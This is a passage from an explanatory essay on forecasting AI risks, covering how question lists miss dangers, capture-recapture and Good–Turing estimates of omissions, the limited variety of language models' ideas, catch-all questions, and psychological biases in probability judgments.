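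Other AI-risk systems from 2026 automate different parts of forecasting. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the experts in a Delphi panel with language models. In a Delphi panel, people give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise. This helps estimate a risk that somebody has already picked. The paper describes AI-assisted hacking as one of the most developed areas of AI risk modelling, so estimates may improve first for a danger that people are already watching.

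*LITMUS* (2026) comes closer to choosing which risks to consider, although it produces summaries of risks instead of forecasting questions. It breaks a proposed use of a language model into simple tasks, pairs each task with risks from an existing list, and searches the scientific literature for passages that support or fail to support each pairing. Human experts checked a random sample, and their judgments agreed well with the results. The method worked for risks with plenty of literature but performed poorly on those with little.

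Hillebrandt's system would probably have the same problem if someone ran it on a whole library. It would draft thousands of questions about a danger that appears in 500 papers, and perhaps only two about a danger that appears in a single blog post. His limit of three questions per topic stops the popular danger from filling the list, but the system would still miss the other one if nobody thought to include the blog post.

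## Estimating how much a set of questions misses

The finished list of questions doesn't show that a blog post is missing, so the people who run the system have no obvious way to notice. They can still estimate how much they are missing, most directly by waiting and comparing the questions with what happened. Two faster methods rely on how often people, or language models, independently come up with the same ideas.

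### Looking back

An organisation can measure its past coverage by listing the important events of a period and counting those for which a relevant question was open beforehand. It has to make the list without looking at the questions, because otherwise people tend to remember the events that somebody asked about.

EMBERS, a system for forecasting protests in ten Latin American countries, shows how to measure misses properly. It began operating in November 2012 with support from IARPA. According to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014), the system emailed each warning to IARPA. The date of the email counted as the date of the forecast, so the developers couldn't backdate a warning. Every month, analysts at a separate organisation, MITRE, scored the forecasts against a list of protests they had compiled from newspapers, so the developers couldn't leave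 out protests the system had missed.

An audit of AI questions would need a few more rules, because someone who knows about a hack will find that almost any old question about AI and cybersecurity seems relevant to it. The auditors should decide in advance what counts as relevant. A strict rule would accept a question only if the event would have settled it, while a looser one would also accept questions whose forecasts the event should have changed a lot. It would be sensible to report both figures, since the choice can matter enormously. (In the conditional trees study, platform questions covered 6% or 45% of the experts' ideas about alignment, depending on whether partial matches counted.)

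Any rule for deciding whether a question covers an event should apply to the question's wording, not to what forecasters had in mind. The RAND Forecasting Initiative describes a question on its site that closed because of monkeypox. Even at the end, the most common word in the forecasters' explanations was "covid", and monkeypox came third. The question covered monkeypox, so any failure was one of detection.

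The auditors also need the date each question opened and its wording at the time. They should set a minimum lead time, perhaps 30 days, so that questions opened after rumours had started don't count. Ideally, the people who match events to questions wouldn't know which events were real. Mixing in plausible events that never happened would help with obscure cases, but the matchers would probably recognise the famous ones. A language model whose training ended before the period could match those without hindsight.

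A single coverage figure can hide the gaps that an audit is meant to find. Suppose questions covered 90 of 100 routine events, such as model releases, but only two of ten surprises. Overall coverage would still be 84%. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) deals with this by separating protests that happen fairly regularly from rare or significant ones, and it also reports events that the system missed. For each missed AI event, auditors could look for a description dated before it happened. If they found one, the event was an unasked development. If they didn't, it may have been an unknown unknown.

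The small number of events is a harder problem to solve. Latin America had hundreds of protests a month, but a year might contain only 30 AI events that everyone agrees were important. If questions covered 12 of them, estimated coverage would be 40%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 58%. One year's audit could therefore distinguish terrible coverage from good coverage, but couldn't show whether a new way of choosing questions had raised coverage by ten percentage points.

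If anyone has audited coverage of AI events in this way, the results are hard to find. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes fairly close, but it evaluates forecasts only on questions that had resolved, so it leaves out events that nobody asked about. Auditors would also have to decide whether a question counts as open when its own writer has abandoned it. A person who had written many of Metaculus' AI questions told the post's author that he would soon resolve up to 40 overdue ones, but 18 months later he hadn't. Checking the record for one event, such as the attack on Hugging Face, takes far less work than an audit, but it can't provide a coverage rate.

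### Comparing two lists

An audit comes too late to help with the events it covers. An organisation can estimate what a current list is missing by using capture-recapture, a method from ecology. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who came up with it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl. Researchers can use it for any search in which two or more people look for a finite number of things.

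Suppose one team lists 60 ways in which AI could cause a disaster, another team separately lists 50, and 20 scenarios appear on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 50 scenarios, or 40%. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the scenarios, then the first team found about 40% of those too, so its 60 scenarios are 40% of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{20} = 150$$

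Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of scenarios on both. Together the teams listed $60 + 50 - 20 = 90$ different scenarios, so an estimated 60 remain unlisted. The margin of error is large. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 110 to 185 scenarios in total, or 20 to 95 unlisted. Webster and Kemp also found that some widely used versions of the formula often give estimates that are too small.

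The calculation depends on the teams being independent. Suppose they had read the same reports, or used language models with similar training, and 40 scenarios appeared on both lists. The estimate would then be

$$\frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75$$

Together the teams would have listed only 70 different scenarios, 20 fewer than before, but they would appear to have missed just five. Their apparent coverage would rise from 60% to 93% because their lists overlapped more. The interval around the estimated total would also narrow, to about 69 to 81, so the wrong estimate would look much more precise.

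More generally, if the true number of scenarios is $N$, the estimate tends towards

$$N \times \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_{12}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that each team lists a given scenario and $p_{12}$ is the chance that both do. Independence makes the fraction equal to one. If shared reading doubles the overlap, the estimate halves.

Even if the teams work separately, the estimate will be too low when some dangers are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 150 scenarios, 50 obvious and 100 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of listing each obvious one and a 10% chance of listing each obscure one. Each list will contain about 50 scenarios, and the overlap will be about $50 \times 0.8^2 + 100 \times 0.1^2 = 33$. The estimate will be about 76, roughly half the true number.

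The estimate can also be far too high if an organisation asks one team for biological dangers and the other for cyberattacks, because the lists will hardly overlap. It also rises if whoever compares the lists fails to recognise that two differently worded scenarios are the same. If that person had found 10 matches instead of 20, the estimate would have doubled to 300.

Software engineers use this method to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects. If inspectors mostly find different defects, there are probably many left. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate, which suggests that two lists of AI dangers are too few. Having more lists also allows tests for some kinds of dependence. But the organisation has to keep the lists separate, which a group brainstorm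 doesn't do. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method requires the number of defects each inspector alone found and the number both found.

Obvious dangers will nearly always increase the overlap between teams, so a low estimate of what is missing isn't very reliable. A high estimate is more useful, because a small overlap is good evidence that the list is far from complete if the teams had similar instructions and someone matched their scenarios carefully.

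### Counting ideas that only one person had

A simpler method works on a single pile of proposals. Suppose 200 people each name one AI danger, and 30 of them name something that nobody else did. The estimated chance that the next person will name something new is

$$\frac{30}{200} = 15\%$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) traces to I. Good and Alan Turing's efforts to break German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. The estimate works because any one of the 200 proposals is new compared with the other 199 only if nobody else named it, which is true of 30 of the 200.

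What the method estimates is the missing mass, the total probability of everything nobody has named yet. If $P(x)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person names danger $x$, the missing mass is

$$M = \sum_{x \text{ not yet named}} P(x)$$

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that the estimate and the missing mass are very close on average. The missing mass varies with who happens to be asked, but the paper shows that the chance of it exceeding its average by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$, where $n$ is the number of proposals. For a gap of ten percentage points, this limit is about 14% with 200 proposals and about two in a billion with 2,000.

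So the statistics are sound, but $P(x)$ is the chance that somebody will mention a danger, not the chance that it will happen. A danger that is almost certain to happen this year could have a $P(x)$ of zero because nobody would think to mention it. The 15% also doesn't show how many ideas are missing. It could consist of 30 ideas that one person in 200 would name, or 3,000 ideas that one person in 20,000 would name.

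The estimate is more useful for deciding whom to ask next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes an algorithm that estimates, for each of several experts, the chance that another request will produce something new and interesting. An organisation could use this to stop paying for interviews with a group whose ideas have begun to repeat, and interview another group instead.

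Neither Good–Turing nor capture-recapture can detect a danger that every source has the same reason to leave out. For example, Metaculus and the regulated American exchanges both avoid many questions about terrorism. Comparing their lists would show plenty of overlap on benchmarks and company announcements, and the missing terrorism questions wouldn't affect the estimate. If an organisation tells every expert to name only events that are at least 10% likely, less likely events will be missing from every list.

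### Do different models have different ideas?

Language models can speed up this work, because an organisation can ask ten of them for 1,000 dangers each in an afternoon. But if the models all produce similar ideas, ten lists will be little more useful than one. FutureSearch had trouble getting varied ideas for question topics, which was an early sign of this problem.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model and measured how similar the answers were, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A score near 1 means that two texts are very similar, and unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2.

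When a model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of the requests. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add less variety than expected.

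However, 0.8 may be less alarming than it sounds. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, point out that two answers to the same request will be fairly similar even if they contain different ideas, because they share a subject and a format. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. (In a more cautious version of their paper than the one Schaeffer and colleagues quote, Jiang and colleagues say that the score for unrelated texts was only meant to show the scale.)

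The objection accounts for only part of the effect, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, which is closer to what a warning system needs. When they had 15 newer models write a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, down from 90.2% in the original study.

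Many other metaphors appeared, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, but most of the rarer ones came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors instead of one. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 appeared only in answers that gave several. This suggests asking a model for a long list of dangers rather than the most important one, although nobody knows how well results about metaphors apply to AI risk.

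### Getting more variety

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tried several ways to get more varied ideas. The task was to invent products for college students that would sell for less than $50. The human ideas came from students on a product design course. The table shows the diversity of each set of ideas, measured as one minus the average similarity between ideas in the set.

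| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with random personas such as a nursing student on night shifts | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had picked | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
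| GPT-4o, with a plain request | 0.679 |
| Existing ideas that a model made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

Pooling models from four companies brought diversity close to the students' level, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. But GPT-4 Turbo did almost as well alone, so the main advantage of pooling may be that nobody needs to know in advance which model is best. The choice of model can matter a lot. For example, o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored only 0.495 because it repeatedly proposed desk organisers. The models all date from February 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

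Personas seem less reliable than the table suggests. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2024 study by Boussioux and colleagues, in which GPT-4 proposed business ideas for reducing waste. Random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons, and in one they raised the average similarity from 0.47 to 0.56. Asking for boldness also backfired, because the model kept adding scents to the products.

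Rewording prompts has made models' ideas only somewhat more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most models would say and then do something else. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's 830 ideas for fitness products covered 85 distinct combinations of categories, and stepwise instructions raised this to 103. People's ideas covered 196. The number of categories the model used stayed at 23, so it was only combining familiar elements in new ways.

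A model tends to begin each separate session with the same popular ideas, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses separate sessions to get independent proposals and estimate what a list is missing. Two hundred sessions might produce only four ideas that appear once, giving a Good–Turing estimate that just 2% of the next proposals will be new. This may be correct for that model with that prompt, but it doesn't show that the list of dangers is 98% complete.

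Keeping everything in one long session gives more variety but breaks the calculation, because the model can see its earlier ideas and avoid them. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, did this with a version of GPT-4. They had it invent about 1,200 student products in a session and estimated from the repeats how many it could produce in total. If a source picks at random from $T$ equally likely ideas, the expected number of different ideas after $N$ attempts is about

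$$T\left(1 - e^{-N/T}\right)$$

With a basic prompt, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, and Meincke and colleagues estimated that the model could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas. With a prompt that told it to draft a list and then make it bolder and more varied, 11.7% were repeats and the estimate rose to 4,700. The model was the same, so the estimated increase of a thousand came from the change of prompt. As Meincke and colleagues say, the method estimates how many ideas a particular technique can find, not how many exist.

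Even those figures are rough. Popular ideas repeat more often than the formula assumes, which makes the estimate too low, but the model could see its earlier answers, which makes it too high. The estimate also depends on what counts as a repeat. Meincke and colleagues counted two ideas as the same only if their similarity was at least 0.8, so a gel seat cushion and a memory foam one, at 0.74, counted as different.

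A better test is whether a model's ideas include those that people had without it. Terwiesch and colleagues matched each of 200 student ideas to the nearest idea in a growing pool from GPT-4o. The average distance (one minus similarity) was 0.546 with 100 ideas in the pool, and 0.478 and still falling with 1,000. The distance for the hardest student idea to match fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

Terwiesch and colleagues describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems generous. A distance of 0.478 means a similarity of about 0.52, slightly below the 0.55 that the earlier study by Meincke and colleagues found between a phone charger worn on the wrist and a belt for carrying keys. Differences in writing style probably explain some of the distance, but the model doesn't seem to have produced most of the students' ideas after 1,000 attempts.

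An organisation that uses models to list AI dangers could run the same test against a list from people who haven't seen the models' answers. It might have trouble finding such people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three of their prompts, but didn't use the results as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

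## Questions that leave the cause open

An organisation that can't tell whether its list of dangers is complete can write a catch-all question, which specifies a harm or its size but leaves the cause open. One example is Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage in 2021 dollars.

In 2030, an AI system that schedules deliveries to hospitals might mix up two drugs, killing 150 patients. The Metaculus question could cover that accident even if nobody had written about this use of AI before.

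In one copy of the page, 135 forecasters had a median of 75% and a mean of 64.1%, so a minority must have given much lower probabilities. The forecast had reached 80% by late 2025, according to the list of related questions beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023).

A government would find it hard to know what to do with that 80%. It could pay for accident investigators or make companies report failures, which would help whatever the cause. But the forecast gives a hospital regulator no reason to look at drug deliveries.

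A catch-all question also makes a poor alarm once its probability is high. Suppose researchers discover a new danger that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster by the deadline, independently of everything else. The forecast should then rise from 80% to

$$1 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 82\%$$

and nobody would notice a change of two points. A question about that particular danger might have gone from 1% to 10%.

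Asking about several dates helps a little, because a jump in one year's figure would be easier to spot than a small rise in the total, though it still wouldn't reveal the cause. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has a separate probability for each year. In one copy, traders gave a 25% chance of an incident by the end of 2026, 45% by the end of 2027 and 54% by the end of 2028. If nothing had happened before 2027, the chance of an incident during that year would be $20/75$, or about 27%. The equivalent figure for 2028 is 16%.

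### Deciding whether AI was to blame

Whoever resolves the question still has to determine what caused the disaster. The LessWrong post *Probability of AI Caused Disaster* describes Metaculus' criteria, which require the event to involve an AI system "behaving unexpectedly". A disaster doesn't count if a human ordered it or caused it through negligence, such as by not monitoring the system properly.

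These exclusions could rule out many real accidents. In the hospital example, investigators might well conclude that a pharmacist should have checked the drugs. A strict reader would then resolve the question as No, even though 150 people had died. The criteria also exclude every case in which criminals use an AI that works as they intended, so the question leaves the cause less open than it first appears.

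By contrast, Manifold's question about $1 billion in AI damage requires the incident to be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output, and one that would not have happened without the AI. Each death counts as $10 million of damage. The rules give a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves as a qualifying example. But they also require a single event and exclude cumulative damage from several incidents, and 100 suicides over a year look more like 100 incidents than one.

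Another question, Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, requires the AI to be the primary cause, meaning that it is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge that no human reviews and the bridge collapses, the deaths count. The case is different if an engineer reviewed the design. Courts can take years to decide who was at fault in a case like that, and this question closes in 2027.

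Financial damage is an especially awkward criterion. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value when an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular, and asked whether that counted as a disaster. The author found two questions whose criteria didn't explicitly exclude it, although their writers presumably meant something else.

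One way to avoid arguing about causes is to rely on what people say about them. The infrastructure question by dschwarz and will_aldred required that a disaster be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. This is easier to check, but attackers who concealed their use of AI would also have kept the answer at No. (It did resolve No, as nearly everyone expected.)

A better solution is to separate the harm from its cause. Metaculus has a question on whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% within five years or less, which requires only a count of people. A companion question by Tamay, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, is about whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to an AI failure. The LessWrong post multiplies the two forecasts:

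$$0.33 \times 0.40 \approx 13\%$$

If investigators never agreed on the cause, the companion question might be impossible to resolve, but the population question would still have a clear answer. The same approach would work for smaller harms that officials already count, such as hours of power cuts or failed bank payments. But storms cause power cuts too, so news about AI would change the forecast only slightly.

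### The car that won't start

A catch-all question covers causes nobody has imagined, but a forecaster still has to put a number on them. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people do this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using diagrams that sort the possible causes of a car failure into branches. They give the details in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

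Students looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "All Other Problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities".

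Anyone who noticed that some failures were missing should have counted them under "other". Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group that saw a short diagram | Missing branches | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the short diagram | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
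| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The consistent answer is what people with the full diagram gave to "other" plus what they gave to the three missing branches. The first group of students moved only about 16% of the missing failures into "other", since

$$\frac{14.0 - 7.8}{46.8 - 7.8} \approx 0.16$$

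They added the rest to the branches they could see. The battery, for example, went from 26% of failures to 43%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. This seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures, compared with 16% for the students. But only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram, so the difference may not mean much, and even 41% is a poor result for professionals who only had to remember the ignition.

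In a second study, people who saw a short diagram also thought that a starting failure from any cause was less likely. This is more worrying for catch-all questions, because a forecaster has to estimate the total from whatever short list of causes she has in mind.

Slovic and colleagues checked the answers on the short diagrams against those on the full one, not against records of real breakdowns. The longer list might have made people overestimate how often the starting system and ignition fail, in which case the consistent answer for the remainder would be too high. The results show that people answer differently when the list changes, but not that the larger remainder is accurate.

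Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the mistake: the missing causes don't come to mind (availability), people are unsure which branch a fault belongs to (ambiguity), or they trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important branches (credibility). Trust would be a fairly sensible reason. If a researcher hands people a diagram of car trouble, they will naturally assume that she didn't leave out the ignition on purpose. A forecaster reading an expert report on the dangers of AI may also assume that nothing important is missing, but with less justification, since the experts don't know what they have left out.

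### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this kind of result in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the formula. If $s(A)$ is how strong the evidence for $A$ seems to someone, and $B$ is the only alternative, then

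$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

The theory assumes that a general description seems no better supported than the sum of its parts. If $H$ consists of $H_1$ and $H_2$, then

$$s(H) \le s(H_1 \text{ or } H_2) \le s(H_1) + s(H_2)$$

where the middle term is the support for a description that names both parts. Naming the parts, which psychologists call unpacking, may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make them pay more attention to ones they knew.

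Suppose four possible causes of an AI disaster each have a support of 1, and "no disaster" has a support of 6. A forecaster who considers each cause separately and adds up their support would put the chance of a disaster at $4/(4+6) = 40\%$. If the words "a disaster from any cause" bring only half of that support to mind, she will say $2/(2+6) = 25\%$. Her forecast could therefore leave out a cause she hasn't imagined, even though a catch-all question covers it.

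Support theory suggests that an organisation cannot estimate the probability of unknown causes by subtracting the forecasts for known causes from the forecast on a catch-all question. If the catch-all forecast is 25% and the forecasts for four separate causes are 8% each, subtraction gives the unknown causes a probability of −7%.

Koehler and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 115 students and staff at Stanford. Participants read about college students who were each majoring in one of four social sciences. For each student, they estimated the probability of each major from a course the student had taken. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but 108 of the 115 participants gave totals above that.

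The totals were higher when the course was typical of social science students. A statistics course, for example, is relevant to all four subjects, so it made each seem more likely, although it can't have made all of them more likely at once. Koehler and colleagues found that the more evidence people have for one possibility, the less thoroughly they think through the alternatives. If the same is true of AI, people would pay less attention to dangers that aren't in the news after a year of alarming news about hacking.

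A recent survey of experts fits this pattern, although it doesn't test it. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a different group of experts gave a median estimate of 62% for the chance of any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. This is lower than the Axios survey's 85%, even though the period is much longer and the death threshold far lower. But the risks in the Axios survey overlap, so the true total could be well below 85%, and the survey's definition of catastrophe included "civilizational-scale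 intangible impacts" as well as deaths and financial losses.

Not every psychologist accepts support theory. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the excess to random errors in how people recall past cases. If a person misreads each remembered case with probability $d$, then a true probability of $p$ produces an average estimate of

$$(1 - 2d)\,p + d$$

With $d = 0.1$, people would give each of four equally likely possibilities 30% instead of 25%, for a total of 120%, even if they overlooked nothing. Errors of this sort push small probabilities up, so on this theory people should overestimate a small remainder, putting a 5% remainder at 14%.

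Both theories could be partly right. The noise formula can't explain the car experiment by itself, because it would leave a remainder of 46.8% almost unchanged. Support theory has trouble explaining other findings. For example, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less, while support theory implies exactly 100%. So it would be a mistake to raise every catch-all forecast by a fixed amount.

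Using AI forecasters may not remove the problem. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models' probabilities break the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on pairs of opposite expressions, and the percentages they gave didn't always add up to 100, though probably for a different reason. The effect of unpacking is at least easy to measure in models, because an organisation can put a catch-all question to a model in one session and the same question with a list of causes in another, with no record of the first answer.

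### Do AI forecasters look for what they missed?

In April 2026, FutureSearch measured how often AI forecasters consider why they might be wrong (Schwarz 2026, *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*). It compared its own forecasting agent with agents built on three leading models of the time. A Gemini model read the written reasoning behind every forecast on 1,367 questions and ranked ten habits by prominence. The habits come from Tetlock's research on good forecasters, and three of them concern gaps in the forecaster's own thinking. The table shows how often each of those three habits ranked among the top three.

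| Habit | FutureSearch | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining how the forecast could fail | 37.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Considering how others would read the evidence | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Looking for events outside any trend | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Schwarz adds up each column and concludes that FutureSearch's agent focused on these habits 61% of the time, compared with 15%, 9% and 7% for the others. The totals are probably too high, because a forecast with two of the habits among its top three counts twice. The true share for FutureSearch's agent could be from 38% to 61%, still well above the other agents' totals.

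FutureSearch's agent was also the most accurate of the four, but Schwarz cautions that the habits may not be the reason. The agent's reasoning has headings such as "Strongest Arguments for No", so the format may explain part of the gap. FutureSearch also has an interest in the result.

The bottom row matters most for a warning system, and even the best agent scored only 2.9% there. The agents mostly looked for ways a known question could turn out differently. For example, FutureSearch's agent gave an 84% chance that Congress would pass a temporary funding law, and listed a shutdown lasting several months as a way that forecast could be wrong. That is useful, but a long shutdown is a familiar possibility.

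Human forecasters don't have a reliable method for this either. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, published a list of possible precursors of an existential catastrophe, with six members' estimates for AI. The estimates ranged from 1% to 40%, and one member said they wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

### What to do when a new possibility turns up

Philosophers and economists have a theory of growing awareness, which describes how someone's probabilities should change when they think of a new possibility. Bayes' rule, the ordinary rule for learning from evidence, doesn't cover this case because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the person already has in mind.

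Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule in *“Reverse Bayesianism”*. When a new possibility appears, it takes the same proportion of probability from every old one, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. If the new possibility gets probability $r$, then each old possibility $A$ changes to

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = (1 - r)\,P_{\text{old}}(A)$$

It is called reverse Bayesianism because it moves probability from existing possibilities to new ones, whereas Bayes' rule normally takes probability from possibilities that have been ruled out and divides it proportionally among those that remain.

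For example, a forecaster believes that the first major AI disaster will start in one of three places: financial trading (50%), the power grid (30%) or hospitals (20%). A colleague then points out that it could start in the water supply, which she had never considered. If she gives water 20%, the others shrink by a fifth:

| Where the disaster starts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Financial trading | 50% | 40% |
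| Power grid | 30% | 24% |
| Hospitals | 20% | 16% |
| Water supply | Not considered | 20% |

Trading is still two and a half times as likely as hospitals, which seems reasonable because learning about water gave her no new information about trading or hospitals.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that this doesn't always hold. In one of their examples, someone whose partner claimed to be working late sees them enter a friend's house and suspects an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party. A party would explain the evidence just as well, so an affair should become less likely compared with an ordinary friendship. Similarly, if the forecaster gave trading 50% because of several recent crashes, and her colleague had instead pointed out that faulty data might have caused them, her probability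 for trading should fall more than her probability for hospitals.

Neither version of the theory helps her choose $r$. The rule works the same way whether she gives the water supply 1% or 90%. It also doesn't help her before her colleague speaks, when she needs to know how much probability to reserve for causes she hasn't thought of.

In later work, Karni and Vierø allow for people who know that they are missing something and set aside some probability for it. But the theory takes the size of that reserve from the person's own beliefs and gives no rule for what it should be. Suppose the forecaster had set aside 10% for "somewhere else". She could now move some of that to water, but having missed something so obvious, she might reasonably decide that her reserve should have been larger. Good–Turing estimates don't supply the number either, since they are about what people mention rather than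 what happens.

A track record is probably the best available substitute. If five of the last 20 serious AI accidents had causes that weren't on anyone's list a year earlier, 25% would be a sensible starting estimate for the probability of an unlisted cause. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 47%, and the next 20 accidents may not resemble the last 20.

### How large the loss could be

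Even an accurate probability of a disaster does not measure how large the disaster would be. Nassim Taleb objects to yes-or-no forecasts for this reason. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real-World Payoffs* (2020), he argues that predicting whether something will cross a threshold is a very different skill from handling the consequences, because in some fields a few extreme events account for most of the damage.

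Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI accident that does more than $1 billion of damage, and that larger accidents become rarer according to a power law. The chance of damage above $x$ billion dollars is then

$$P(L > x) = 0.1\,x^{-\alpha}$$

for $x$ of at least 1, where a smaller $\alpha$ means that huge losses are more common. For any $\alpha$ above 1, the average damage from an accident that passes the threshold is $\alpha/(\alpha - 1)$ billion dollars. With $\alpha = 3$ this is $1.5 billion, and with $\alpha = 1.1$ it is $11 billion. The yes-or-no forecast is 10% in both cases, but an insurer would have to charge about seven times as much in the second.

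In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Philip Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers reply that nobody has to choose between improving probability estimates and protecting against extreme losses. Forecasting tournaments were designed to improve judgments on well-defined questions, not to measure the size of the worst disasters. A government can't protect itself against everything, so to decide what to spend money on, it needs some idea of which extreme events are more likely.

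They are right about this, but it doesn't answer Taleb's complaint about any particular question. A series of questions with rising thresholds goes further, because together they show roughly how fast the probability falls as the damage grows. Metaculus has the beginnings of one. In late 2025, its question about 100 deaths or $1 billion stood at 80%, and one about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion stood at 40%.

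If accidents happen independently, the 80% chance of at least one implies an expected 1.6 accidents, and the 40% chance implies 0.5. Raising the thresholds therefore cuts the expected number only about threefold, whereas under a power law with a finite average loss it would have to fall roughly tenfold or more. Either these forecasters think the very largest disasters account for most of the expected harm, which would support Taleb, or they haven't compared the two questions. The second explanation is quite plausible, since the companion question had 41 forecasters and the original had 141.

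A similar series on Manifold produced contradictory forecasts. According to the LessWrong post, traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had traded on either question. The highest thresholds in any series have the lowest probabilities, and ordinary scoring rules give forecasters little reason to work on those questions.

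### Questions with a blank to fill in

Short-answer questions let the forecaster name the outcome instead of giving a probability to one that somebody else chose. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* is motivated by the idea that the most important developments are often unknown unknowns, which are hard to list as options. One of its example questions is which company the US government will buy more than 5% of by September 2025. A platform with only yes-or-no questions would need a separate one for every company, and probably wouldn't have one for the company that turned out to be the answer.

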